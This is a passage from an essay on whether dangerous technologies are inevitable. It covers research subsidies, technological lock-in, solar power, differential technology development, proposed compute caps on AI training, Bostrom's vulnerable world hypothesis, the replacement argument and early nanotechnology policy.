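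Established companies often ask for taxes and restrictions to keep out a competitor. Dairy farmers were largely responsible for Canada's ban on margarine, which lasted for most of the period from 1886 to 1949. The music and film industries backed bills in Congress against the phonograph and the video recorder. These industries usually said they were protecting the public. A lobby's support for a restriction is a good reason to ask for evidence of harm from someone who doesn't sell the older product, though the restriction may still be justified.

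### Research money and professional norms

Governments pay for much of the early research behind new technologies, which lowers C for the firms that later use it. When one government withdraws its money, some of the work slows down and some moves elsewhere. In 1996, for example, Congress banned federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, which excluded most work on embryonic stem cells. The field survived because private research carried on and some states provided their own money to keep laboratories from moving abroad.

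Spending more can dramatically speed up a technology's development. Sandberg thinks it likely that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goal forward by at least a decade. But he considers them bad examples for peacetime policy, because in both cases a superpower spent a noticeable part of its budget to beat a rival.

By refusing to work on a project, scientists can make it more expensive and make each laboratory less likely to go ahead with it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace most of the pause with safety rules, such as using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.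 The next year the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

The pause worked while few laboratories had the skills to do the work, nobody yet had a product to sell, and most of the money came from governments. It lasted less than a year, and the scientists who called for it never intended to give up the technology. Professional norms changed how people did genetic engineering, but this episode is weak evidence that those norms could have prevented it.

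### Why research follows the leading technology

Subsidies and taxes would have to last for ever if researchers always went back to the dangerous technology as soon as a policy ended. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, worked out when a temporary policy is enough. In their model, an economy makes goods from "clean" and "dirty" inputs, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Every period, each scientist chooses which of the two to improve and goes where the expected profit is higher. The expected profit from clean research, divided by that from dirty research, is

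(ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1 − α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

Here η is the chance that a research project succeeds, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers who produce it, A is the quality of the existing machines, and α is the share of machines, as opposed to labour, in production.

Each ratio after the first is a separate reason to choose one field over the other. A higher price makes an improvement worth more, which favours the less advanced sector because its product is scarce. More workers mean more buyers for a better machine, which usually favours the bigger sector. Past knowledge favours the more advanced sector, because making a good machine 10 per cent better adds more than making a poor machine 10 per cent better.

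Which of these wins depends on how easily buyers can replace one input with the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If the relative price of clean energy falls by 1 per cent, buyers increase their use of it, relative to dirty energy, by ε per cent. If research is equally likely to succeed in both fields, the whole expression reduces to roughly

(Ac/Ad)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

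With ε above 1, research goes to whichever technology is already ahead. If α is one third and ε is 4, the exponent is 2, so when clean technology is half as good as dirty technology, clean research pays a quarter as much as dirty research. Scientists therefore all improve dirty technology, the gap widens, and without intervention the model always ends in environmental disaster.

In this example, a subsidy that multiplied the profits from clean research by slightly more than four would move every scientist into clean research. If they improved clean technology by 2 per cent a year, it would catch up in about 36 years. From then on, clean research would pay better even without the subsidy, so the government could end it permanently.

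Waiting makes the shift to clean technology harder because dirty technology keeps improving. If the government starts ten years later, it has to multiply clean profits by about six instead of four, and the subsidy has to last 46 years instead of 36. The economy also grows more slowly at first, taking six years instead of four to reach the output it would otherwise have reached in one.

A temporary policy is enough only if the two inputs are close substitutes (ε of at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 in the example) and the environment is still healthy enough to survive the transition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing even after all research has become clean, so the policy has to be permanent. If ε is below 1, the economy needs both inputs together, and only an end to growth prevents disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a research subsidy with a tax on pollution,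 because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would do unnecessary economic damage.

There is good evidence that research responds to prices. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of air conditioners, which found that innovation made them cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices rose in the 1970s. Another study found that energy prices affected American patents for energy-saving inventions between 1970 and 1994. The review chapter *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022) calls the evidence for this kind of response ample.

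In this model, the risk that firms will move abroad is less serious than it sounds. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues (2009) added a second country and found that regulating only the richer one might prevent a global disaster if the inputs were close enough substitutes. This is probably because other countries will want the clean technology once it is better. The finding is much less reassuring for a dangerous technology that has no good substitute.

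The model also deals with harm that builds up gradually from factory pollution. Moving most scientists out of a field would do much less good if a single remaining laboratory could cause a catastrophe.

### Increasing returns

In the model above, the leading technology gets its advantage from knowledge, but it can also get one from its users. The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, because makers learn from experience or because users benefit from having the same equipment as everyone else. He imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers favor one side, everyone else follows, and a chance event as small as a dog running into the road on the first day might decide which side that is.

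In his formal model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose that buyers value their preferred technology 1 unit more than the other, and that each earlier sale of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Buyers follow their own preferences until one technology leads by more than ten sales. After that, even buyers who naturally prefer the other technology choose the leader, so its lead keeps growing. One technology is certain to win this way eventually, after about 120 sales on average, and each is equally likely to win.

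A government could settle this contest at the start by buying eleven units of A. If B were already 30 sales ahead, the government would have to buy 41. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that an economy can become locked in to a technology that is not necessarily the best, and that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge it. Arthur was thinking of small adjustments, so this need not contradict Acemoglu and colleagues. A subsidy large enough to overcome the lead would work in his model too, and it would be much cheaper early on.

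Real technologies, unlike those on Arthur's island, don't start out equal. If one is much better, a few chance sales of its rivals are unlikely to keep it out of the market, which may be why Allan Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate path dependence. Arthur's result matters most when two technologies are about equally good for buyers but one is much more dangerous, since buyers then have little reason to mind which one a government favours.

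### Solar power

Solar panels are the best example of a technology that governments supported while it was still expensive. According to Sandberg, the price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings cut the price to about 11 per cent (0.8^10) of its starting level and multiply the total shipped by 1,024, which is roughly how much the world's solar capacity grew between 2000 and 2023.

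Somebody had to buy solar panels while they were still expensive. From 1958 the American space programme bought solar cells for satellites, where cost hardly mattered. After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States government bought panels in bulk to test and improve them. Japan began subsidising rooftop systems for households in 1994. The biggest change came in 2000, when a German law guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, several times the market price of electricity. Electricity customers covered the difference through their bills. Other European countries introduced similar schemes, and Chinese manufacturers built enormous factories to supply them, helped by cheap loans and other state support. China introduced its own guaranteed price in 2011.

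Early support can be surprisingly cheap. Suppose solar power starts at four times the price of coal power, and coal's price stays the same. Solar's cumulative output must double a little over six times before its price matches coal's. Until then, the extra that buyers pay over the price of coal power adds up to about 7.6 times the value of everything the solar industry had sold before the policy began, measured at solar's starting price. If those earlier sales were worth $100 million, the extra would be about $760 million.

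This calculation assumes that higher output causes lower prices. But output also rises because panels get cheaper and people buy more of them, and solar manufacturers benefited from progress in the electronics industry too. Nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without the subsidies, but they would almost certainly have fallen later, because few people would have bought unsubsidized panels at the prices of 2000.

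Luke Drago uses renewable energy to argue that the more harm a technology does, the bigger the market for a better substitute. This is true when the harm falls on the buyers, but when it falls on other people, as with coal smoke and carbon dioxide, buyers have little reason to pay more for a substitute. That is why governments had to pay for so much early solar power.

Solar power is also poor evidence that anyone could ban a rival technology. Governments added an alternative to coal and let it compete, but they did not remove coal, and the world burned a record amount of it in 2024. Solar power is still a success, because replacing any amount of coal does some good.

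### Differential technology development

Solar power is an example of differential technology development. Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper, as Nielsen (2024) notes. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research policy in 2022. They advise governments and funders to look at technologies as a group, find the ones that make others less dangerous, and try to change which arrive first.

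They describe three kinds of technology that reduce risk. One kind, safety technology, modifies the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks so that nobody could detonate them without a code. Military officers disliked the locks and installed them slowly, and for years the code on some missiles may have been all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often fail when added to a system that people have already learned to use.

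A defensive technology protects people against a dangerous one without changing it. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer would break most of the encryption now in use. Nobody has built one that powerful, but in August 2024 the American standards agency published its first encryption standards designed to resist such machines. This gives banks and governments time to replace their systems, although a spy who copies encrypted messages today could still read them later.

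A substitute technology, such as solar power, does the same job with less risk. It lowers S in the build condition because customers pay only for what the dangerous technology offers beyond the alternative. If the substitute provides 40 of the original 100 units of benefit, S falls to 60, the firm earns 6 against costs of 7, and it doesn't build. Safety and defensive technologies instead lower H, the expected harm. If they cut it from 200 to 20, the firm still builds, but society gains 75 instead of losing 105.

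Promoting protective technologies is politically easier than banning dangerous ones, because scientists welcome new money and resent losing it. It also doesn't require everyone to agree. If twenty funders each have a 10 per cent chance of supporting a vaccine project, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. The same arithmetic makes dangerous projects hard to stop. Private firms are less likely to fund protective technologies, because the return they capture is often low, as it was for the seatbelt. Nielsen therefore treats the market as a crucial part of the problem and wants to bring it into line with differential technology development.

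However, protection can give developers more reason to go ahead, and they may also take more risks, because they expect to pay for less harm. Some defences can only come after the danger, because researchers need to study the threat first. Sandbrink and colleagues think the strategy can still help then, even when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

### Knowing which technologies are dangerous

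All of this depends on telling dangerous technologies from protective ones in advance. Hiram Maxim, who invented a machine gun in the 1880s, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces of different shapes reflect radio waves. Military censors saw no value in his work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design aircraft that radar could hardly detect.

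Even a safer substitute can turn out to be harmful. In 1928 chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons to replace the poisonous gases in refrigerators. The new chemicals seemed ideal because they were neither toxic nor flammable. In 1974 two other chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. By then refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans worldwide depended on them, and governments did not agree to limit them until 1987. Many manufacturers switched to related chemicals that did not damage the ozone layer but were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

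This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology around 1980. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people know least about its effects then. By the time they understand the harm, companies have invested in the technology, customers rely on it, and changing it is expensive. Sandberg adds that the people with most at stake often don't hear about a technology until it is too late for them to influence it.

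Some dangers are easier to foresee. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg thinks prediction is also more reliable when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. But one possible safety measure he lists is to create organisms with an unnatural genetic code, which could not exchange genes with wild ones, and he admits that these organisms might gain an advantage over natural life. The mirror bacteria that scientists have warned against come from the same field of research.

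The Collingridge dilemma is a good argument for reversible policies. A research subsidy that goes to the wrong technology wastes money, but the government can stop paying it. A government can also prepare to restrict a technology without restricting it yet, as some researchers want governments to do for AI.

### Limiting AI through chips

Governments may be able to limit AI development by controlling specialised chips, as they limit nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium. Creating one of the most capable AI models requires a long computation, called training, on thousands of these chips. A few factories make nearly all of them.

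In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more intelligent than people. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored data centre. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient ways of training AI.

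The limit of 16 chips makes the cap hard to break in secret. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations. The cap would also ban training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could still use existing models.

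A serious objection is that the work could move abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pause by only those two countries might last a couple of years. They argue that the two governments together could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join, but accept that the political will for this does not exist.

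They also admit that the treaty would give up useful AI, cost industry and investors money, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these losses because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will give more weight to the medicines and economic growth that a long pause could delay. The case for the cap therefore depends mainly on how dangerous advanced AI is.

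Much of the technology for enforcing a cap does not exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Peter Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares five plans for halting or restricting AI. (Peter Barnett, who also works at the institute, is a different person from Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize.) They judged that governments could already track chip shipments and inspect data centres, but that there were no working prototypes of chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use. One of the plans would need little of this technology because it halts all production of advanced chips, and rival states could easily check whether the factories were running. Another, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, combines limits on computing with stricter liability for systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent.

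Peter Barnett argued in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that governments may soon lose the ability to restrain AI in this way. Chips are spreading to more countries and owners, partly through smuggling, and developers are learning to train one model across many small, separate sites. Training also keeps getting more efficient. Estimates suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low estimate, four years of progress would shorten a training run on 16 chips from five years to about three weeks. At the high estimate, one year of progress would shorten the same run to about a month.

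A cap on training would also come too late if somebody had already trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. Its files are easy to copy, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. A cap may become politically harder to impose as people come to depend on AI and AI companies grow richer and more influential.

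These are plausible reasons for concern, but they don't show how soon the option will disappear. The highest estimate of efficiency gains is twenty times the lowest, and Barnett himself says that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Most computing power for AI is still in a fairly small number of large data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

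Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways of monitoring chips, and make companies report what their systems can do. None of these measures would stop anyone from building AI now, and he considers their downsides relatively small. But he also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This would give those companies more customers and more control over who can do AI research.

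## How the belief in inevitability leads to policy conclusions

People who expect a dangerous technology to arrive whatever they do still disagree about how to respond. Drexler and his co-authors thought nanotechnology was coming and wanted early work on defences. The founders of Mechanize think full automation is coming and invite engineers to speed it up. Each policy needs an extra premise, because the prediction that a technology will arrive doesn't establish which response is best.

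### Four policies from one prediction

| Policy | Extra premise | When the premise fails |
|---|---|---|
| Build first | An early lead lasts, and we would use it better than our rivals | Rivals catch up quickly, or build only because we did |
| Leave it to the market | People can correct any harm afterwards | A single accident is irreversible |
| Prepare defences and adapt | Defences are possible and can be ready in time | Attack stays easier than defence |
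| Accept mass surveillance and global government | Some future technology would devastate civilisation without them, and they would do less harm | No such technology exists, or the new powers lead to tyranny |

The first policy is common in discussions of national power. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes a White House order of January 2025, which declared that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI. A government that follows this policy may start an avoidable race if other countries would otherwise have held back.

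Adam Thierer, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, defends the market policy, calling it "permissionless innovation". He thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody makes a compelling case that the technologies will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems later. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, objects that Aaron Wildavsky, a scholar of risk whose work Thierer uses, favoured trial and error only when the errors were small enough to learn from. That condition would allow trial and error with phone apps but not with mirror bacteria that could escape from a laboratory.

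Thierer also warns that heavy regulation would hold back innovation and economic growth. Anyone who believes this accepts that governments can stop some technologies, or at least slow them down. A supporter of the market policy could answer that strict rules only drive the work abroad, but even then the rules would affect who builds the technology and when.

Someone can believe that technological development is largely determined and still argue for preparing defences. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom points out that even if people were bound to develop every possible technology, the order in which they developed them could still matter. But developing defences first doesn't help if the weapon will always be easier to make than the defence, and the paper is mainly about that possibility.

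### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck. If they did, they could not put it back.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which a nuclear bomb can be made from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, without plutonium or enriched uranium. Even if a government closed every physics department, somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it. The government could also confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and many cities would probably be destroyed.

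According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent even crimes that almost everyone opposes, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

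The argument about many developers also applies here, but to billions of people instead of twenty laboratories. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon, whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, so police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss about eight.

Other black balls would tempt governments or ordinary consumers to do harm. If submarines were easy to track, for example, a nuclear power might think it could destroy all its enemy's missiles by striking first. A technology could also let millions of people each make a small profit from an activity that ruins the climate when they all do it. Or a technology could cause a disaster by accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of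 the bomb's ingredients.

Bostrom thinks giving up technological development in general is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. But he supports giving up particular lines of research, which is closer to what the computer scientist Bill Joy meant by relinquishment. For instance, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because it could make bombs easier to build. He also suggests a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines to make it.

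These measures protect only against particular dangers. For general protection, he says, the world would need extremely effective policing to stop individuals and strong global governance to stop states. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. At $140 a person, this would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly 1 per cent of the world's output.

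Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He argues only that his hypothesis is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also accepts that surveillance could help despots and that a bad world government might be impossible to replace, and he offers "no judgment" on the overall balance.

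He does argue against waiting until the danger is obvious, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he concedes that its existence would make oppression more likely.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a black ball this century and the system would certainly prevent the resulting disaster. If the system also had a 15 per cent chance of producing a permanent tyranny that was equally bad, the world would be safer without it. Nobody has good estimates of either probability.

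A world government that could stop every destructive use of a technology could probably also stop people from developing it, so the technology would no longer be inevitable. Bostrom's hypothesis assumes less than the inevitability claim does, because it leaves open whether development will continue and whether governments will change.

### If we don't build it, someone else will

According to the replacement argument, refusing to build a technology is pointless because someone else will build it. This is often a good reason to doubt that one refusal will prevent a technology for ever. But refusing can still matter, because the other developer may build it later, take different precautions, answer to different people or attract fewer imitators.

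Suppose a company could build a dangerous technology in three years, and if it refuses, a rival will certainly build it in four. A defence will be ready in five years either way. Until then, each year with the technology carries a 2 per cent chance of an accident that kills a million people. If the company builds the technology, the world is exposed for two years and the risk is about 4 per cent. Refusing cuts the exposure to one year and the risk to 2 per cent, which saves about 20,000 lives on average even though the technology still arrives.

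The delay also postpones any benefits. Refusing is still better if the technology would save 5,000 lives a year, but if it would save 30,000 a year, the delay does more harm than good.

Going first can also help rivals follow, since it proves the technology works and gives them something to copy. Bostrom notes, however, that the Soviet bomb programme would have succeeded within another year or two without its spies in the Manhattan Project. The American project therefore affected when the Soviets got the bomb much more than whether they got it.

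The best defence of helping to develop a dangerous technology is that a careful developer may replace a careless one. Suppose a careful company would build the technology with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and its rival with a 10 per cent risk. If exactly one of them will build it, the careful company halves the risk by going ahead.

This defence depends on how the rival would behave. If the careful company refuses and there is only a 40 per cent chance that the rival will build the technology, the risk is 4 per cent, so refusing is safer. If the rival will build it in any case, the careful company adds a second source of danger by building it too, and raises the risk from 10 to 14.5 per cent. A company that uses this defence therefore needs evidence that its own work will stop a more dangerous developer from building the technology.

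People who take part also hope to influence how others use the technology. Leo Szilard urged the American government to demonstrate the atomic bomb over an unpopulated area, but the United States dropped it on two cities. After the war, many Manhattan Project scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little say in nuclear policy. The founders of a company may keep more control over what they build than scientists on a military project, but investors or governments can still overrule them.

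### Glover on personal responsibility

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, examines the replacement argument as an individual might use it. In his example, a scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas chamber guard could use the same excuse, since somebody can always be found to do such work. Even so, he thinks the argument is hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges actions by their consequences.

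Glover begins with a different excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred bandits who each steal a bowl of beans from one of a hundred villagers. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Every villager loses a whole meal again, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. To avoid concluding that the second raid was harmless, he proposes a principle of divisibility. If similar acts by a hundred people together cause a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a hundredth of it.

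The same principle applies to large engineering projects. If a hundred engineers each bring the technology in the earlier example forward by three or four days, together they bring it forward by about a year, and each is responsible for about 200 of the 20,000 expected deaths. This doesn't refute the replacement argument, though, because an engineer the company could replace immediately might not have changed the date at all.

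Glover answers the replacement argument by pointing out that taking the job has side effects. The scientist could spend the time on useful research instead, while the person who would otherwise get the job might not. A scientist who refuses on principle may influence colleagues and can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job in order to do it slowly would have to lie every day, and Glover doubts that people can easily confine so much dishonesty to one part of their lives.

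He also describes "spirals", in which one person's choice changes what others do. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Similarly, if enough respected scientists turned down weapons work, others might become ashamed to accept it, and employers would find it harder to replace those who refused.

But Glover admits that side effects sometimes favour taking the job. A scientist might have no influence over colleagues, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. He also rejects the view, which he associates with the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that people should refuse to take part in evil even if refusing does no good.

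Glover tests that view with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but they offer to free nineteen if a foreign visitor shoots one. Glover thinks that a visitor who refused in order to keep his own hands clean would make other people suffer for it. The example is a powerful argument for taking part in something terrible, but the visitor knows what will happen if he refuses, while a weapons scientist can only guess who would take the job instead and how well they would do it.

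### Whether people accept what seems certain

If people come to like whatever they expect to happen, calling a technology inevitable could weaken opposition to it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested that premise in two studies. Just before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people who supported neither party. They varied how likely each respondent thought it was that George W. Bush or Al Gore would win, and asked how desirable each result would be.

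Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, even if he belonged to the other party. *Sour Grapes and Sweet Lemons* (Jost, Jimenez and Kay, 2001), an earlier paper on the same survey, reported that people without a party showed no such pattern. In the second study, 203 students judged a large or small change in tuition fees that had a low, medium or high chance of happening. When the change mattered enough to them, they rated even a fee increase as more desirable if it was more likely.

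Expecting a restriction does not always make people like it. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) compared restrictions that were certain to take effect with identical ones that might not. In one experiment, participants read that lower city speed limits would make people safer. Some then read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change was certain, while others read that it would probably happen.

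Compared with a control group, people who thought a restriction was certain viewed it more favourably and cared less about the freedom they would lose. People who thought they might still escape it had the opposite reaction. Laurin explained the first reaction to the Association for Psychological Science by saying that when she can't do anything about a restriction, "I'm better off if I just give up".

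Later research found similar changes outside the laboratory. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies, one of them preregistered. People in San Francisco became more favourable to a ban on plastic water bottles in the days after it took effect. The same happened with a smoking ban in Ontario and with Donald Trump's presidency in the United States. In 2025 researchers in Munich and Vienna reported seven studies, including surveys on workplace smoking bans in Europe, seatbelt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands, according to IFLScience. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), they concluded that many people soon stop resisting such rules once they are in force. These studies support the general idea but do not repeat the original experiments.

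None of these studies was about a dangerous technology, and a person who rates a fee increase a little higher might still vote against it. If the effect does apply to technology, a company might reduce opposition by persuading people that its product is certain to arrive, and a government might make a ban more popular by making it seem permanent. The speed-limit experiment suggests that certainty matters most, so people who hear that a technology will probably arrive but could still be stopped may become more determined to stop it.

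### The criticism that talk of inevitability removes choices

Some scholars object to talk of inevitability because it makes political choices look like facts of nature. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, argued in 2008 that technological determinism is part of a public discourse that puts technology "beyond political intervention and control". Dotson quotes her and argues that people who believe technology develops by its own logic think the government's job is to help everyone adapt. On this account, officials then never consider whether to change or refuse the technology, and its promoters can avoid blame by presenting their decisions as necessary.

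Dotson's example is American farming in the mid-twentieth century. Supporters of large, centralised farms used the word "agribusiness" to present them as the next stage of progress. Drawing on work by the historian Shane Hamilton, Dotson argues that this language helped justify government support for corporate farming and discouraged debate about its disadvantages. It is hard to know how much the language mattered, because large farms also had lower costs and powerful supporters.

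He also thinks the belief can sustain itself. People who have never seen a community control a technology may assume that control is impossible and never try it. He suggests giving them experience of making such decisions locally, as the Amish do.

Oldenburg and Papyshev make a similar criticism of the debate about AI. They compared three texts. In the first, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects AI to destroy humanity unless governments stop its development. In the second, the investor Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring abundance if governments stay out of the way. In the third, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's effects on marginalised communities, expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities take control. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each text presents the future as almost fixed and its own proposal as the only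 way to change it, and that this leaves less room for flexible policies based on evidence.

Their use of "determinism" is too broad. Someone who predicts disaster unless governments act is saying governments can prevent it, which is nearly the opposite of the inevitability claim. The comparison also relies on a single text from each group. Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in national AI policies, but say they did not study how these ideas reach policymakers. Governments may have adopted the policies for other reasons, such as military rivalry or lobbying, and used the language of inevitability to defend them.

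Defenders of the inevitability claim can also reply that a convenient claim may still be true. Flood insurers benefit when people expect floods, and floods still happen. Scholars who want more public control of technology also have a motive to believe that such control is possible. Neither side's motives can settle whether a particular technology would be built anyway. That question requires evidence about costs, rivals and past attempts at restraint.

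The criticism about responsibility is stronger, because it holds even if the technology was inevitable. A minister who says that someone else would have built it still has to explain why it arrived when it did and under those safety rules.

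## Nanotechnology policy from 1986 to today

### Drexler's assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler called the machines that would do molecular manufacturing "assemblers" and expected them to be about the size of bacteria. He argued that such machines could work because living cells already contain something similar. Ribosomes make proteins by following genetic instructions to link small molecules into chains. Drexler expected engineers to start by designing proteins, use those to make tougher tools, and eventually build with materials such as diamond.

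A single assembler would be too slow to be useful. Drexler thought its tiny mechanical arm could easily make a million movements a second, but even if every movement added an atom, the arm would take about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. Useful production would need enormous numbers of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them was for assemblers to copy themselves. In Drexler's example, one machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and then both machines do the same. After ten hours the number has doubled 36 times, to about 69 billion. With unlimited materials and energy, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

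Self-copying was also the danger. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's 1986 warning that tough, omnivorous replicators could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this the grey goo problem.

In *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler and his co-authors later argued that an accident could hardly produce a replicator that lives in the wild. They compared such a replicator to a car that forages for fuel in a forest. Either machine would be harder to design than the ordinary kind, cost more and break down more often. They worried more that somebody would eventually build a dangerous replicator on purpose, perhaps out of spite.

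### Why Drexler wanted to lead

Drexler thought somebody would build assemblers despite the danger. In *Small, but Determined* (2004), Cyrus Mody quotes Drexler's prediction that their emergence "seems almost inevitable", because each step would bring the next within reach and offer immediate rewards. This argument requires every stage of the work, as well as the finished assembler, to bring rewards.

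*Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds 2003) reports that Drexler at first kept quiet about his ideas because he feared what they might lead to. But he soon realised that if he could think of them, so could other people. He later discovered that the physicist Richard Feynman had described the basic principles decades earlier. Drexler concluded that silence would not stop the technology and that the responsible course was to guide it. In 1986 he, his wife Christine Peterson and some friends founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare for it.

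Drexler wrote that a "leading force", trustworthy or not, would develop assemblers first, probably under the control of one or more governments. He hoped that democracies would lead and would design defences in advance, ready to build as soon as the first assemblers worked. He admitted that even vigorous preparation seemed unlikely to prevent a time of danger.

A scenario in the 1991 book, also on the Foresight Institute's website, shows that trying to lead can be dangerous too. A Japanese laboratory builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons. A French laboratory soon builds a different design, and an American one follows a year later with military funding. None of the great powers is particularly hostile, but their strategists realise that whoever gets far enough ahead could safely attack everyone else, and commercial rivalry turns into a secret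 arms race. In this story, secrecy destroys trust and barely slows the spread of the technology.

The institute also wrote voluntary guidelines for researchers, modeled on the American rules for genetic engineering. The guidelines aimed to keep replicators from surviving outside controlled conditions, for instance by making them depend on special materials. We can't know how well the guidelines would work, because nobody has built a replicator.

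### Joy's case for giving it up

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made much the same forecast but reached the opposite conclusion. In his April 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Things made with these technologies might copy themselves, and a small group might be able to make them with knowledge and ordinary equipment, whereas a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large facilities. Joy thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

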